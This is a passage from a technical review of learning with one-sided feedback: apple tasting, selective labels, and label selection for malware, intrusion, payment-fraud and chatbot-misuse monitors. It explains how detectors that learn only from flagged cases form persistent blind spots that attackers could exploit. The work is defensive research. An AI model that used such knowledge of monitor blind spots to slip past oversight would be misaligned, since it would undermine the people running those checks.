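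Another of Helmbold and colleagues' rules adjusts the rate of tasting over time. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) applies it to a classifier that predicts when an expert would disagree with an automatic label. If the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, nobody asks the expert and the error stays hidden. The rule therefore tastes some of the cases where the classifier predicts agreement, each with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t the number of cases tasted. With 3 mistakes in 400 tastings the rate is 10%, and with 3 in 40,000 it is 1%. After a long period with few mistakes, the rule checks very few cases, and a new kind of misuse could go unnoticed for some time. Brantley and colleagues also had to raise the rate where one answer was far more common than the others, as "harmless" is in a monitor's traffic.

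### How far the guarantees reach

Research from 2023 to 2026 clarified when apple tasting is possible and how many mistakes the learner makes. Raman and colleagues showed that if some rule in a known class labels every case correctly, the worst-case number of mistakes over T cases stays constant, grows like √T, or grows like T, in which case the learner fails to learn.

One of their examples closely resembles a blind spot. Suppose exactly one kind of case, out of unlimited kinds, is harmful. A learner that sees every label can pass everything until its first miss, which reveals the harmful kind, so it makes only one mistake. An apple-tasting learner, which sees labels only for the cases it flags, must make on the order of √T mistakes over T cases, because the harm is rare and could be anywhere. If instead only one kind is harmless, the apple-tasting learner can flag everything until its first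 false alarm, so it also makes only one mistake.

Raman and colleagues also settled a question that Helmbold and colleagues had left open, about data in which no rule is always right. They showed that the learner makes at most 3√(L·T·log T) more mistakes than the best rule, in expectation. Here L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that the best non-random learner makes in the worst case when it sees every label.

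Random checks are not strictly necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the first widely applicable method that uses no randomness. When only one kind of case is harmful, the learner counts how many cases of each kind it has passed and tests a kind once its count reaches about √T. In a million cases, it tests after every thousand or so of the same kind. The method's general bound on mistakes is of the order of √(L·T·log T), slightly worse than with randomness, and the gap widens when labels are noisy. If the best rule makes √T mistakes, a randomised learner makes on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, and a deterministic one makes on the order of T^(3/4). For a million cases, those are roughly 1,000 and 32,000, leaving out constants.

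Devale and colleagues let the learner choose the order in which it judges a fixed collection of cases, as an operator could with a day's stored traffic. This adds a fourth pattern, in which mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But by their criteria, the single harmful kind still leads to about as many mistakes as the square root of the number of cases.

The worst-case theorems apply to few real monitors. Even the set of single cut-offs on a continuous scale has infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary who picks every case can force mistakes indefinitely. Grant and Leslie avoid this problem by assuming that the probability of harm follows a logistic regression model. They use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one set of model parameters at random from those still plausible and acts as if it were true. If the plausible models give different answers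 for a case, some draws will lead the learner to investigate it. The expected extra loss, compared with knowing the true model, is of the order of √(d·T·log T) for d features and T cases. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of cases doubles the total extra loss and halves the extra loss per case.

Jiang and colleagues use a rule with no randomness, which adds a bonus to each case's score and flags the case if the sum exceeds the cut-off. The bonus is larger the less the case resembles those already labelled. This method takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the average loss down to ε. Their guarantee for a learner that labels everything for an initial period and then stops learning requires on the order of 1/ε³ rounds.

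Both methods assume that the true model never changes, so they can fail under drift. When a kind of request has thousands of old labels marking it harmless, its bonus is close to zero and the plausible models agree about it.

### Sculley's spam filters

*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) asks whether learners need this machinery in practice. One of its applications is email filtering for users who never open the spam folder. They can report spam that reaches the inbox, so the filter can learn from its misses, but nobody corrects it when it puts a good message in the spam folder. Labels therefore come only from messages the filter did not flag, the opposite of a monitor whose flagged cases alone are labelled.

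Sculley found that one-sided feedback, where only flagged cases are labelled, can severely impair a classical learner such as the Perceptron. The apple-tasting conversion of Helmbold and colleagues could request more labels than necessary. Both an active learning method designed to request few labels and an unmodified margin-based learner could be significantly more effective than the conversion, even when one class was rare.

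The difference between the Perceptron and a margin-based learner explains much of this. A Perceptron changes only after a mistake. If it gets labels only for its positive predictions, it can learn only from false positives, so every correction makes it less inclined to predict positive. A margin-based learner also adjusts after a correct prediction that was close to the boundary, which here makes it more inclined to predict positive. Monitors trained with the logistic loss behave more like the margin-based learner, so Sculley's result is a reason to doubt that flagged-only labelling would gradually make them stop flagging anything.

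The spam result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which also covers logistic models. Spam messages share many words, whereas the theorem is about a group that shares nothing with the rest. A detector can also miss all of a small group like that and still perform well overall.

### Selective labels

In apple tasting, the learner's own predictions decide which labels it receives. In other settings, the labels available to a new model depend on past decisions by people or an older system. A bank knows whether an applicant repaid only if it granted the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffended only if a judge released him. Lakkaraju and others named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

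Whoever made the decisions may also have known things that the records omit. Imagine 100 defendants with identical files. The judge releases 60 who make a good impression in court, and 6 of them reoffend. Of the other 40, 20 would have reoffended if released. A model trained only on the files and the recorded outcomes would estimate the risk at 10%, but the true risk for people with this file is 26%. More records of the same sort would not change the estimate.

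A new monitor can inherit a gap in the same way. If its training data come from cases that an older keyword filter flagged, the data contain no misuse that avoided the keywords. Randomly sampling cases for labelling would help from then on, but the operator can label past cases only if it kept them.

### Passed cases as unknown or as safe

The monitor passes 99,600 cases each day, which engineers can either leave out of training or add with the label "harmless". A database that records every case without a confirmed violation as 0 does not distinguish "unknown" from "harmless".

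One reason to add the presumed-harmless cases to the training data is that the reviewed cases are so unlike ordinary traffic. Of the 400 cases that reviewers label, 75% are misuse, compared with 0.6% of all traffic. A model trained on those 400 alone has almost no examples of ordinary use to learn from and may score harmless messages far too high. Only 300 of the 99,600 presumed-harmless labels, or 0.3%, are wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, they would probably do little damage.

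The wrong labels fall exactly on the cases the monitor misses, so they are not random. Each day, all 200 cases of unfamiliar misuse receive the label "harmless", which makes 6,000 wrong labels in a month. If a random audit then finds five such cases, the wrong labels outnumber these five correct ones 1,200 to one unless engineers remove the wrong labels. The 100 borderline misses also enter training as harmless. If retraining pushes their scores towards zero, they become confident misses, and uncertainty sampling can no longer find them either.

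The choice can determine whether a partly detected kind of misuse becomes fully detected or goes undetected. Suppose 1,000 harmful messages of one kind arrive each month, and the monitor flags only 400 of them because of incidental differences in wording. Suppose also that the retrained model gives every message of this kind the same score, equal to the share of them labelled harmful.

- If engineers treat passed messages as safe, 400 of the 1,000 labels are harmful. The score becomes 0.4, and the monitor now flags none of them. The next month adds 1,000 more "harmless" labels, and the score falls to 0.2.
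- If engineers leave passed messages out, all 400 labels are harmful. The score rises to near 1, and the monitor flags the whole kind.

If the monitor had flagged 600 at the start, the first treatment would also have worked, because a score of 0.6 is above the threshold. But leaving out passed cases doesn't help with a kind of case that the monitor never flags. Jiang and colleagues' greedy learner leaves out passed cases and still gets stuck.

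Treating passed cases as safe is easier to defend for card payments than for chatbots, because cardholders report many of the frauds that monitoring misses. At least one method for detecting payment fraud assumes that unreviewed payments are genuine. The victim of a scam written with a chatbot may never know that a chatbot was involved, so the miss may go unreported.

The same labels also distort comparisons between monitors. Suppose a new monitor flags the same 400 cases as the old one plus the 200 cases of unfamiliar misuse. Its true precision is 500/600, or 83%, compared with 75% for the old monitor. If every case the old monitor didn't flag is labelled harmless in the test data, the 200 new detections count as false alarms, and the new monitor's measured precision is 50%.

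## Evidence from malware and intrusion detection

Malware researchers can test the retraining loop over long periods by collecting files dated across several years, training a detector on the oldest, and running it forward month by month. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of Android apps and then left it unchanged. Its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is high only when both are high.

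The detector went out of date because the apps kept changing. Malware authors add new functions, alter their programs to avoid detection, and produce new families (groups of malicious programs with a common origin or behaviour). Harmless apps also change with every update.

### Where the labels come from

Analysts can label only a small part of the samples that arrive. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) puts new Android malware at more than 300,000 samples a month and cites an estimate that analysts can review about 80 a day. If that is the rate for one person, reading the malware alone would take about 125 analysts working every day, and harmless apps are far more numerous.

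Many labels therefore come from antivirus companies. VirusTotal runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag it as malicious. That number changes as the companies update their products, and Haque and colleagues note that the companies may take weeks to agree on a new variant. *SEED* (2026), which describes another detector for small label budgets, lists flipping labels as one of the difficulties specific to security.

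Late verdicts matter for blind spots because they don't depend on the detector's own score. If a detector scores a file at 0.002 and other companies' products identify it as malicious a month later, engineers get a label for a confident miss that they never sent for review. They can use that label only if they kept the file, and they won't get one if all the products have the same weakness. Delay also affects how a detector should be designed. *ActDroid* (2024) simulated late labels and found that choices that assume instant labels can be misleading.

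Most experiments leave out this second source of labels. Chen and colleagues assume that VirusTotal's verdicts settle on the right answer over time. When the selection rule picks a file, they supply its settled verdict at once, and they keep the verdicts on all other files out of training. This isolates the effect of the selection rule, but a company that also collects late verdicts could recover from some misses sooner than the experiments suggest.

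The verdicts also determine which malware is in the test. For one of their two collections, Chen and colleagues counted an app as malware only if more than 15 engines detected it, and as harmless only if none did. This rule leaves out malware that only 1 to 15 engines detect, and would count malware that no engine detects as harmless. *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool for working out family names from antivirus reports, warns that files with high-confidence labels are likely to be less evasive. The published miss rates may therefore be too low for the malware that is hardest to detect.

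### Chen, Ding and Wagner's Android study

The larger collection in the study has about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, roughly one in ten of them malicious. Chen and colleagues trained the first detector on the apps from 2012, tuned it on those from the first half of 2013, and tested it on the following five and a half years. Each month the selection rule picked 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps for labelling, and the retrained detector was then tested on the next month's apps. A second collection has about 100,000 apps from 2019 to 2021.

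Without retraining, the detector missed 38% of the malware on average. The best earlier method was usually a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling. With 200 labels a month, about 5% of the apps that arrived, it missed 14.1% of the malware in the older collection and raised false alarms on 0.86% of the harmless apps. Chen and colleagues' method missed 9.4% and raised false alarms on 0.48%. In the newer collection, the linear classifier missed 40.3% of the malware and their method missed 27.7%.

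With uncertainty sampling, increasing the budget from 50 to 400 labels a month reduced the linear classifier's misses in the older collection only from 16.9% to 12.9%.

Chen and colleagues changed both the model and the selection rule. The model uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to map similar apps to nearby points. Training keeps any two malicious apps, or any two harmless apps, within a distance m of each other. It pulls members of the same malware family closer still, and pushes malicious and harmless apps at least 2m apart. A new malware family should then land closer to known malware than to harmless apps. An earlier contrastive method, CADE, treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and harmless apps. When Chen and colleagues trained a model that way on mostly harmless data, it put half the apps of a new family, admogo, in or near the harmless region.

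Their selection rule, pseudo loss, treats the detector's verdict as correct and measures how badly it fits the app's nearest labelled neighbours. Suppose an app judged harmless should lie within 0.5 of its harmless neighbours and at least 1.0 from its malicious ones, and the detector gives two apps the same score of 0.002, judging both harmless. The first lies 0.2 from its harmless neighbours and 1.3 from its malicious ones, so the rule adds nothing to the usual measure of uncertainty. The second lies 0.7 from its harmless neighbours and 0.8 from its malicious ones. It misses each threshold by 0.2, so the rule adds 0.4 to its uncertainty and moves it ahead in the queue. However, if the network places a new malware family among the harmless apps, these distances don't help the rule find it.

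With 200 labels a month in the older collection, the new model missed 11.9% of the malware under ordinary uncertainty sampling and 9.4% under pseudo loss. So about half of the improvement over the linear classifier came from choosing different apps to review.

Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty based on similarity withstands drift better than a classifier's own confidence, because a new malware family should look unlike anything already labelled. They did not separately measure how confident ordinary neural networks are about new families, and their most direct evidence is about a single family.

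### A family that uncertainty sampling never selected

In June 2014, both the linear classifier and the new model missed more than 28% of the month's malware. Of those misses, 47% belonged to the ransomware family Mecor, and both detectors missed every Mecor app. Pseudo loss selected some of the Mecor apps for labelling that month, and the new model's F1 rose from 0.83 in June to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling selected no Mecor apps, and the linear classifier's F1 stayed low for the rest of 2014.

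Mecor therefore looks like a blind spot of the linear classifier. Chen and colleagues do not give the Mecor apps' scores, but every Mecor app must have scored at least as far from 0.5 as the 200 apps the rule selected.

Random selection would probably have found the Mecor family. If June was a typical month for 2014, about 4,900 apps arrived and about 480 were malicious, which implies that the detector missed roughly 64 Mecor apps. A random sample of 200 apps would have included two or three of them on average, with a 93% chance of at least one. Two or three labels might not have been enough to correct the detector, however.

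New labels can also have little effect when old ones far outnumber them. Chen and colleagues point out that if reviewers label 5% of each month's apps, the new labels make up less than 1% of the training set. They therefore continue training from the previous month's model instead of starting from scratch, so that the newest labels have more influence. For an ordinary neural network with uncertainty sampling and 200 labels a month, this reduced the miss rate from 19.7% to 15.9%.

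### CITADEL

Haque and colleagues' detector, CITADEL, also learns from apps that nobody has labelled. It scores a slightly altered copy of each app, and if its confidence is at least 95%, it uses that verdict as the training label for a more heavily altered copy. Most of these labels should be right, and they require no human work. But if CITADEL confidently judges a malicious app harmless, the app enters training as harmless, just as it does when engineers treat every passed case as safe. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier system, DroidEvolver, that relied on its own verdicts without human labels. Later research found that it quickly poisoned itself. CITADEL gets new human labels every month, which should limit the damage for the kinds of app that reviewers see.

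CITADEL chooses those apps by adding up three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: a small margin between the two classes, low confidence, and distance from the nearest labelled app. Margin and confidence are equivalent when there are two classes, so the total is twice the uncertainty plus the distance. An app that the detector passes with near certainty can get at most 1 point, all of it from distance. A familiar-looking app that the detector scores at 0.25 would rank equally high. Malware that the detector confidently passes can therefore reach a reviewer if it is very unusual, but probably won't if it resembles labelled apps.

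Haque and colleagues reran the earlier methods on both collections from Chen and colleagues. The table shows the share of malware each method missed. In every test, the methods wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 0.8% of harmless apps.

| Method | 2012–2018, 200 labels a month | 2012–2018, 400 labels | 2019–2021, 200 labels | 2019–2021, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, uncertainty sampling | 14.6% | 12.5% | 46.4% | 38.2% |
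| Chen and colleagues' method | 11.4% | 10.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |
| CITADEL | 10.6% | 9.5% | 31.8% | 23.9% |

CITADEL does best, but its lead depends on the rerun. Chen and colleagues' published miss rates with 400 labels, 7.8% and 21.5%, are both lower than CITADEL's. Haque and colleagues say they excluded the apps used for tuning from later retraining, which makes their test stricter. They also report a large lead on LAMDA, a collection that runs from 2013 to 2025, but that comparison deserves little weight because several of the rival detectors flagged about 90% of harmless apps.

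*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, a 2026 comparison of selection rules, tested labelling budgets from 1% to 10% of each incoming batch. At 10%, most rules came close to the F1 achieved by labelling every sample.

### What the averages hide

F1 and average miss rates are poor measures of how well a detector catches any one family. For 2014, Chen and colleagues' older collection has 5,809 malicious apps in 175 families, or about 33 per family. A detector that missed every app in an average-sized family that year would lose about 0.6 percentage points of recall, which is less than the gap between CITADEL and Chen and colleagues' method on the same collection. Averages over time also hide bad months. With 200 labels a month, the linear classifier missed 14% of malware on average, but more than 20% in nine of the months.

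None of these studies reports how often detectors score new families as harmless with high confidence, or how long such families typically go undetected. In the Mecor case, the linear classifier's F1 stayed low for about half a year, which is only indirect evidence of how long the family itself went undetected.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) gives better figures on errors by confidence. Herzog and colleagues ran ten Android malware detectors, and several variants that measure confidence differently, on apps from 2021 to 2024, giving each detector 400 new labels a month. For each of sixteen confidence measures, they calculated the share of the month's errors that were among the 400 apps ranked most uncertain. The share ranged from 17% to 31%, compared with 11.7% for a random 400. Even with the best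 measure, more than two thirds of the errors were outside the group that reviewers would read.

Some of those errors were in high-confidence predictions. CADE's measure treats an app as doubtful if it lies far from the centre of every known class. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as safest to trust, 16.8% were misclassified, about twice the typical rate of 8.1% for all apps. The detector with the highest F1 was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1%. DeepDrebin, a neural network, had the best ranking overall, but it still misclassified 4.6% of the apps in its most confident half. If its total error rate was near 8.1%, over a quarter of its errors were in that half.

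Herzog and colleagues pool misses with false alarms and do not separate families in their main results, so these figures are not a count of blind spots. They do show that F1 can rise while a detector gets worse at choosing cases for review. In another collection, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month. Over the same period, the chance that it was less confident about a wrong verdict than about a right one fell from 76% to 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

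These results also cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that similarity is more reliable under drift, though they do not settle it. With the same model and predictions, the 400 apps with the highest pseudo loss contained 17.2% of the errors, while the 400 with the lowest ordinary confidence contained 27.4%. But this version of the method did not use Chen and colleagues' family labels, and it used ordinary confidence to choose which apps to label during the run. The percentages also combine misses and false alarms, so pseudo loss could have found more of the misses and fewer of the false alarms than ordinary confidence did.

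A small test with new families is consistent with the pooled figures. *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026) withheld five families from training and checked whether uncertainty could separate them from the families the model was trained on. The best measure ranked a random app from an unknown family as more uncertain than one from a known family only 61% of the time. To catch 95% of the apps from unknown families, an operator would also have had to set aside 71% of those from known families. All of these apps were malware, so the test doesn't show how often a detector would have called them harmless.

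Better measures of uncertainty may help. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) found that systems relying on plain probabilities accepted more wrong predictions than systems using richer measures of uncertainty, though most of the change in its data was in harmless programs.

### Why uncertainty sampling still beats random choice

Haque and colleagues also compared selection rules within their own system, CITADEL, with 400 labels a month. The table shows the share of malware missed when it chose apps at random, only by uncertainty, or only by distance from the nearest labelled app.

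| Collection | Random choice | Uncertainty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 25.4% | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| LAMDA, 2013–2025 | 67.2% | 25.7% | 26.8% |
| MaMaDroid features, 2013–2025 | 76.6% | 54.1% | 53.7% |

This is strong evidence for uncertainty sampling. In the first two collections, it also produced fewer false alarms than random selection. Chen and colleagues also call it "a strong baseline that is hard to beat" for malware, and *ActDroid* needed up to 76% less labelled data when it trained only on apps about which the model had low confidence. Plots in *MORPH* (2024) suggest why. For Android and Windows malware, wrong predictions generally have lower probabilities than right ones. If most errors are uncertain, selecting uncertain samples will find many of them.

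A detector that uses uncertainty sampling can do much better on average than one that uses random choice and still have a blind spot. At the 2012–2018 rates, in a month with 480 malicious apps, a detector would miss about 122 with random choice and about 53 with uncertainty sampling. Those 53 could be scattered across many families and mostly corrected the following month, or they could include 50 apps from a single family that the detector confidently passes every month. The miss rate would be 11.0% in both cases, and an operator who cared only about the total would be right to choose uncertainty sampling.

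Herzog and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Reviewers saw 2.6 times as many errors when cases were selected by the best confidence measure as they would have with random selection, but 69% of all errors still went unread.

Random choice isn't reliable for small families either. If only three apps of a family arrive each month among 4,900, a random sample of 200 will include one about every eight months on average. The distance rule may be better, since it missed about as little malware as uncertainty sampling and can select apps the detector is sure about. Haque and colleagues do not report whether the two rules missed the same families.

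All of these experiments replay old data, and Herzog and colleagues explicitly limit theirs to natural drift, whereas real attackers respond to detection. *Trident* (2026) describes a continuing contest in which malware writers revise their programs in response to what detectors catch. They could in principle also adapt to which cases get reviewed, and so influence what the next detector learns. Chen and colleagues say that every published active learning scheme for malware, including their own, shares this risk, and that defending against it is an open problem. An attacker who finds a blind spot may therefore send much more traffic through it than the replayed data would suggest.

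### Intrusion detection

Intrusion detection researchers have designed systems around this problem. ALADIN, which Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2008, sends analysts both the traffic that its classifier is unsure about and traffic that fits none of the known categories well. On a standard set of simulated network attacks, it found more of the rare categories than earlier active learning systems, using about half as many labels.

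ILAB (Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach, 2017) addresses attack families that are absent from the initial labels and that the classifier confidently labels harmless. It uses part of the label budget on uncertain cases and the rest on families it identifies among both the cases classified as malicious and those classified as harmless. Beaugnon and colleagues compared it with ALADIN and other strategies, and tracked how many families each had discovered as labels accumulated. The malware studies could report the same count, since their datasets already include family names.

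## Evidence from payment fraud and tax audits

Card companies mostly review only flagged payments, but cardholders' complaints give them a second source of labels. Like late antivirus verdicts, complaints can reveal fraud that the model confidently classified as legitimate. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a working system combines the two kinds of label.

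Automatic checks, such as whether the PIN is right, block some payments. A classifier then scores the payments that went through. Investigators phone the cardholders with the riskiest payments, ask whether they made them, and label each payment genuine or fraudulent. When they find a fraud, they block the card and usually check its other recent payments, so one alert can produce several labels. Engineers typically retrain the classifier at the end of each day.

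Nobody phones about the remaining payments. If a cardholder later disputes a charge on their statement, the company labels it as fraud. After a set time, perhaps a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine and adds it to the training data.

### Complaints as delayed labels

In an earlier paper by the same group, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) replayed European card payments from 2013, with about 160,000 payments and 304 frauds a day. They assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day. With the best detector, about 70 of those alerts were frauds, or 23% of the day's total. In data from 2014, the alerts caught 66 of 380 daily frauds, or 17%. Investigators would find some more by checking other payments on the same cards, but most of the frauds could get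 a correct label only from a complaint.

Cardholders report some frauds late and others never. The 2015 experiments assume that every label is available after seven days, although real delays vary widely. If a cardholder overlooks a fraud that the detector also missed, the company trains the detector on it as a genuine payment. The experiments cannot reveal this error because their correct answers come from the same records.

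The main experiment asked how best to use the two kinds of label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model only on the investigators' recent labels and another only on the delayed labels, and compared them with a model trained on both sets together and with the average of the two separate models. For the 2013 data, the share of the top 100 alerts that were fraud was:

| Training data | Precision in the top 100 |
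|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% |
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% |
| Both in one training set | 56.3% |
| Average of two separate models | 69.7% |

In a single training set, a hundred new labels a day have little influence among 160,000 older ones. Training a separate model on the new labels and averaging it with a model trained on the older ones gives the new labels half the weight.

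In their 2017 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger set of more than 75 million payments. They also added a measure that covers all the payments, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment. The model trained only on investigators' labels again produced more precise alerts than the one trained on delayed labels, but it was by far the worst at ranking payments overall.

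That is fairly direct evidence about flagged-only labelling, since a detector without complaints would have only the investigators' labels. But the model also had much less training data than the others, so the selection of the labels may explain only part of the result. A poor overall ranking can also come from scoring ordinary payments too high, as well as from scoring fraud too low.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct for selection bias in the investigators' labels by importance weighting, which gives more weight in training to cases that had a low chance of selection. Precision fell because the payments most likely to be fraud are also the most likely to be selected, so the method gave the least weight to the examples most useful for raising alerts. The same method worked in a control test, where the labels came from random payments above €500. Weighting also can't make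 up for payments that investigators never check, because those payments have no labels to weight.

Both papers dismiss as unrealistic the obvious alternative, which is to have investigators check some payments that are not suspicious. Investigators would ignore such requests, according to the 2017 paper, and each check they did carry out would replace a check on a payment more likely to be fraud.

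### Five exploratory checks a day

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested a small amount of exploration in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*. They used 12 million payments from Worldline, a payments company, over 60 days, or about 200,000 a day. Roughly 0.2% were fraud. Simulated investigators could check 100 payments a day.

The baseline, "highest risk querying", used all 100 checks on the payments with the highest scores. The exploratory versions used 95 checks that way and chose the other five at random, by uncertainty, by a mix of the two, or with an unsupervised method that ignores labels. Another group of methods used all 100 checks on the highest scores, but also added 1,000 unreviewed payments a day to the training set, labeled as genuine. Some methods combined this with exploration. Carcillo and colleagues ran every method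 20 times from the same starting data.

Exploration alone did not beat the baseline, and random exploration and the unsupervised method were significantly worse than it. The best method, which did no exploration, labelled 1,000 randomly chosen unreviewed payments as genuine. This raised precision in the top 100 by 5.84%. With uncertainty sampling added, the gain was similar, at 5.15%.

The assumed-genuine payments probably help because the baseline's 100 daily labels are all for payments that look like fraud. Carcillo and colleagues also tried two standard ways of enlarging a class, duplicating its examples and generating artificial ones, but both worked less well than adding real unreviewed payments. So the gain doesn't come only from having more genuine payments in the training set. Precision was highest when the method added 2% of the day's payments, or about 4,000, and fell when it added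 many more.

A second set of experiments counted cards instead of payments, because investigators phone a person about a card. It also used a more elaborate detector that learned from older payments whose labels had already arrived. The assumed-genuine method again had the highest precision, with a gain of 3.21%, and adding exploration to it lowered precision slightly.

### How much the result says about exploration

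Five random checks a day for 60 days make 300 checks. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, they would find 0.6 frauds on average, and none in 55% of runs. The experiment therefore measures the downside of random exploration but gives it almost no chance to produce a benefit. If the detector confidently passed a kind of fraud that occurred 50 times a day, five random checks a day would find one case about every 800 days.

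Uncertainty sampling would have done little better. When Carcillo and colleagues compared scores with outcomes, 62% of cases scored above 0.99 were fraud, but only 0.35% of those scored between 0.49 and 0.51. At that rate, 300 checks in the middle of the range would find about one fraud. They train the detector on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to far less than a 50% chance of fraud in real traffic. Uncertainty sampling looked much more productive in the worked example of the monitor because half of the uncertain band there was misuse.

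The main measure, precision in the top 100, has a separate problem: it depends only on the day's 100 highest scores. With about 400 frauds a day, a detector could have perfect precision and still miss 300 of them. Suppose 50 of the 400 are of a new kind that ranks around 150,000th of the 200,000 payments, and a better model moves them up to around 1,000th. Precision in the top 100 doesn't change, even though a little more training might now bring some of them into the alerts.

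The other two measures in the study would reflect that improvement, because they use the ranking of every payment. In the example, the area under the ROC curve would rise by about nine points. The second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, shows how precise the detector remains as it flags more of the fraud, and gains by this measure were similar to those in precision. A wider range of methods did well by the area under the ROC curve, so the evidence against methods other than the best one is weaker there. Random exploration did not do well by either measure, which is unsurprising given that it found only 0.6 frauds per run.

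Assuming that unreviewed payments are genuine introduces wrong labels, which the averages also hide. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about two of the 1,000 payments added each day are frauds, so over the 60 days about 120 labels are wrong and nearly 60,000 are correct. Stripe, another payments company, reports in *How we built it* that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, which would halve the number of errors. At either rate, the errors are few enough that average performance can improve.

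As with the monitor's passed cases, though, the frauds that the detector misses are the ones that get wrong labels. Adding five random checks a day would not help much, because each correct label for a hidden kind of fraud would come with about 200 wrong ones. Carcillo and colleagues also tried labeling the lowest-scoring payments as genuine and adding them to the training data. Any fraud among those payments is one that the detector confidently missed.

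Card companies can correct some of this when complaints arrive. But the experiments on single payments did not include late complaints in training, so they are closer to the case of a detector whose misses nobody reports.

### When finding fraud is the only aim

One objection to exploration is that it serves the wrong goal. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, argue that European data protection law requires a person to verify a fraud before a company takes legal action against the user. The classifier therefore never acts alone, and its accuracy on unseen cases matters only as a means of putting more frauds in front of investigators. They give a method one point for each fraud it submits for checking and nothing for anything else.

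By that count, checking the riskiest cases beat uncertainty sampling and other active learning methods. Marfaing and Garcia then tested whether early exploration helps later. They let each active learning method choose the first 100 cases, then switched to checking the riskiest ones. The runs that began with active learning fell behind at the start and stayed behind until every fraud had been found.

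They also built a method that switches among five strategies, including random choice. When a strategy finds a fraud, the method multiplies the probability of using that strategy again by 1.2, and when it doesn't, by 0.8. This did about as well as always checking the riskiest cases. Random checks rarely find fraud, so a rule like this soon makes far fewer of them.

The tests are a weak guide to what happens in a detector that runs for years. They used three public datasets, only one of which contained card payments. No new cases were added to any of them, so every method would eventually reach every fraud, and a blind spot could only cause a delay. A model trained once on the starting sample also did nearly as well as one retrained after every check, so the tests can show little about how much better labels help.

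The argument about goals is stronger than the experiments. An operator who cares only about the frauds found this week should check the riskiest cases. Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how much the operator values finding a kind of fraud the current model would otherwise keep missing, and on how long the detector will be in use.

### Releasing blocked payments

Some companies do randomise, but on the other side of the threshold, among payments the detector would otherwise block. Nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so the selective labels problem arises here too. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat explains how the company dealt with this problem.

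Stripe's model scores payments from 0 to 100 and, in the talk's example, blocks those above 50. Manapat describes retraining the model after a year with the same features and amount of data, and getting a much worse result. The old model had been blocking fraud all year, so the new training data lacked the outcomes of the payments it blocked. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour, but he does not think that explains so large a drop.

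The remedy is to let a random 5% of those payments through and wait to see whether the cardholders dispute them. In training, each released payment gets a weight of 20, because it stands for 20 that the model would have blocked. Manapat works through the arithmetic with invented numbers:

1. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through. Cardholders dispute 10,000 of them as fraud.
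2. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe releases 5,000 at random, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraud.
3. Precision is therefore about 4,000/5,000, or 80%.
4. Multiplying 4,000 by 20 gives an estimated 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

The released payments can be used to count false alarms, here about 20,000 genuine payments that the model would have blocked. They don't include missed frauds, which score below 50 and go through anyway, so the 10,000 misses in the calculation come entirely from complaints. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and nobody disputed them, true recall would be 80%, and releasing more blocked payments would not change the estimate.

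Releasing payments that the detector would otherwise block can still prevent future misses. If the training data lacks the outcomes of blocked fraud, the next version may no longer recognise that fraud and may let it through. But releasing these payments only preserves the detector's ability to catch the kinds of fraud it already catches.

Releasing fraudulent payments costs money, so Manapat recommends releasing many payments that score just above 50 and very few that score near 100, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He reasons that outcomes are most informative where the model is least sure. Like uncertainty sampling, this can miss errors the model makes confidently, which here are false alarms. If 1,000 genuine payments a month score 100, a flat rate of 5% would release 50 of them, while a rate of one in 10,000 would release about one every ten months. The calculation would still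 be correct on average, because that payment would get a weight of 10,000, but in most months the company would see no sign of the problem.

To find missed fraud in a similar way, a company would have to phone cardholders about randomly chosen payments that it had allowed, as Carcillo and colleagues simulated with their random checks. Otherwise it depends on cardholders disputing payments, which takes time. In Manapat's example, the newest training and test data are already two months old when the model goes into service.

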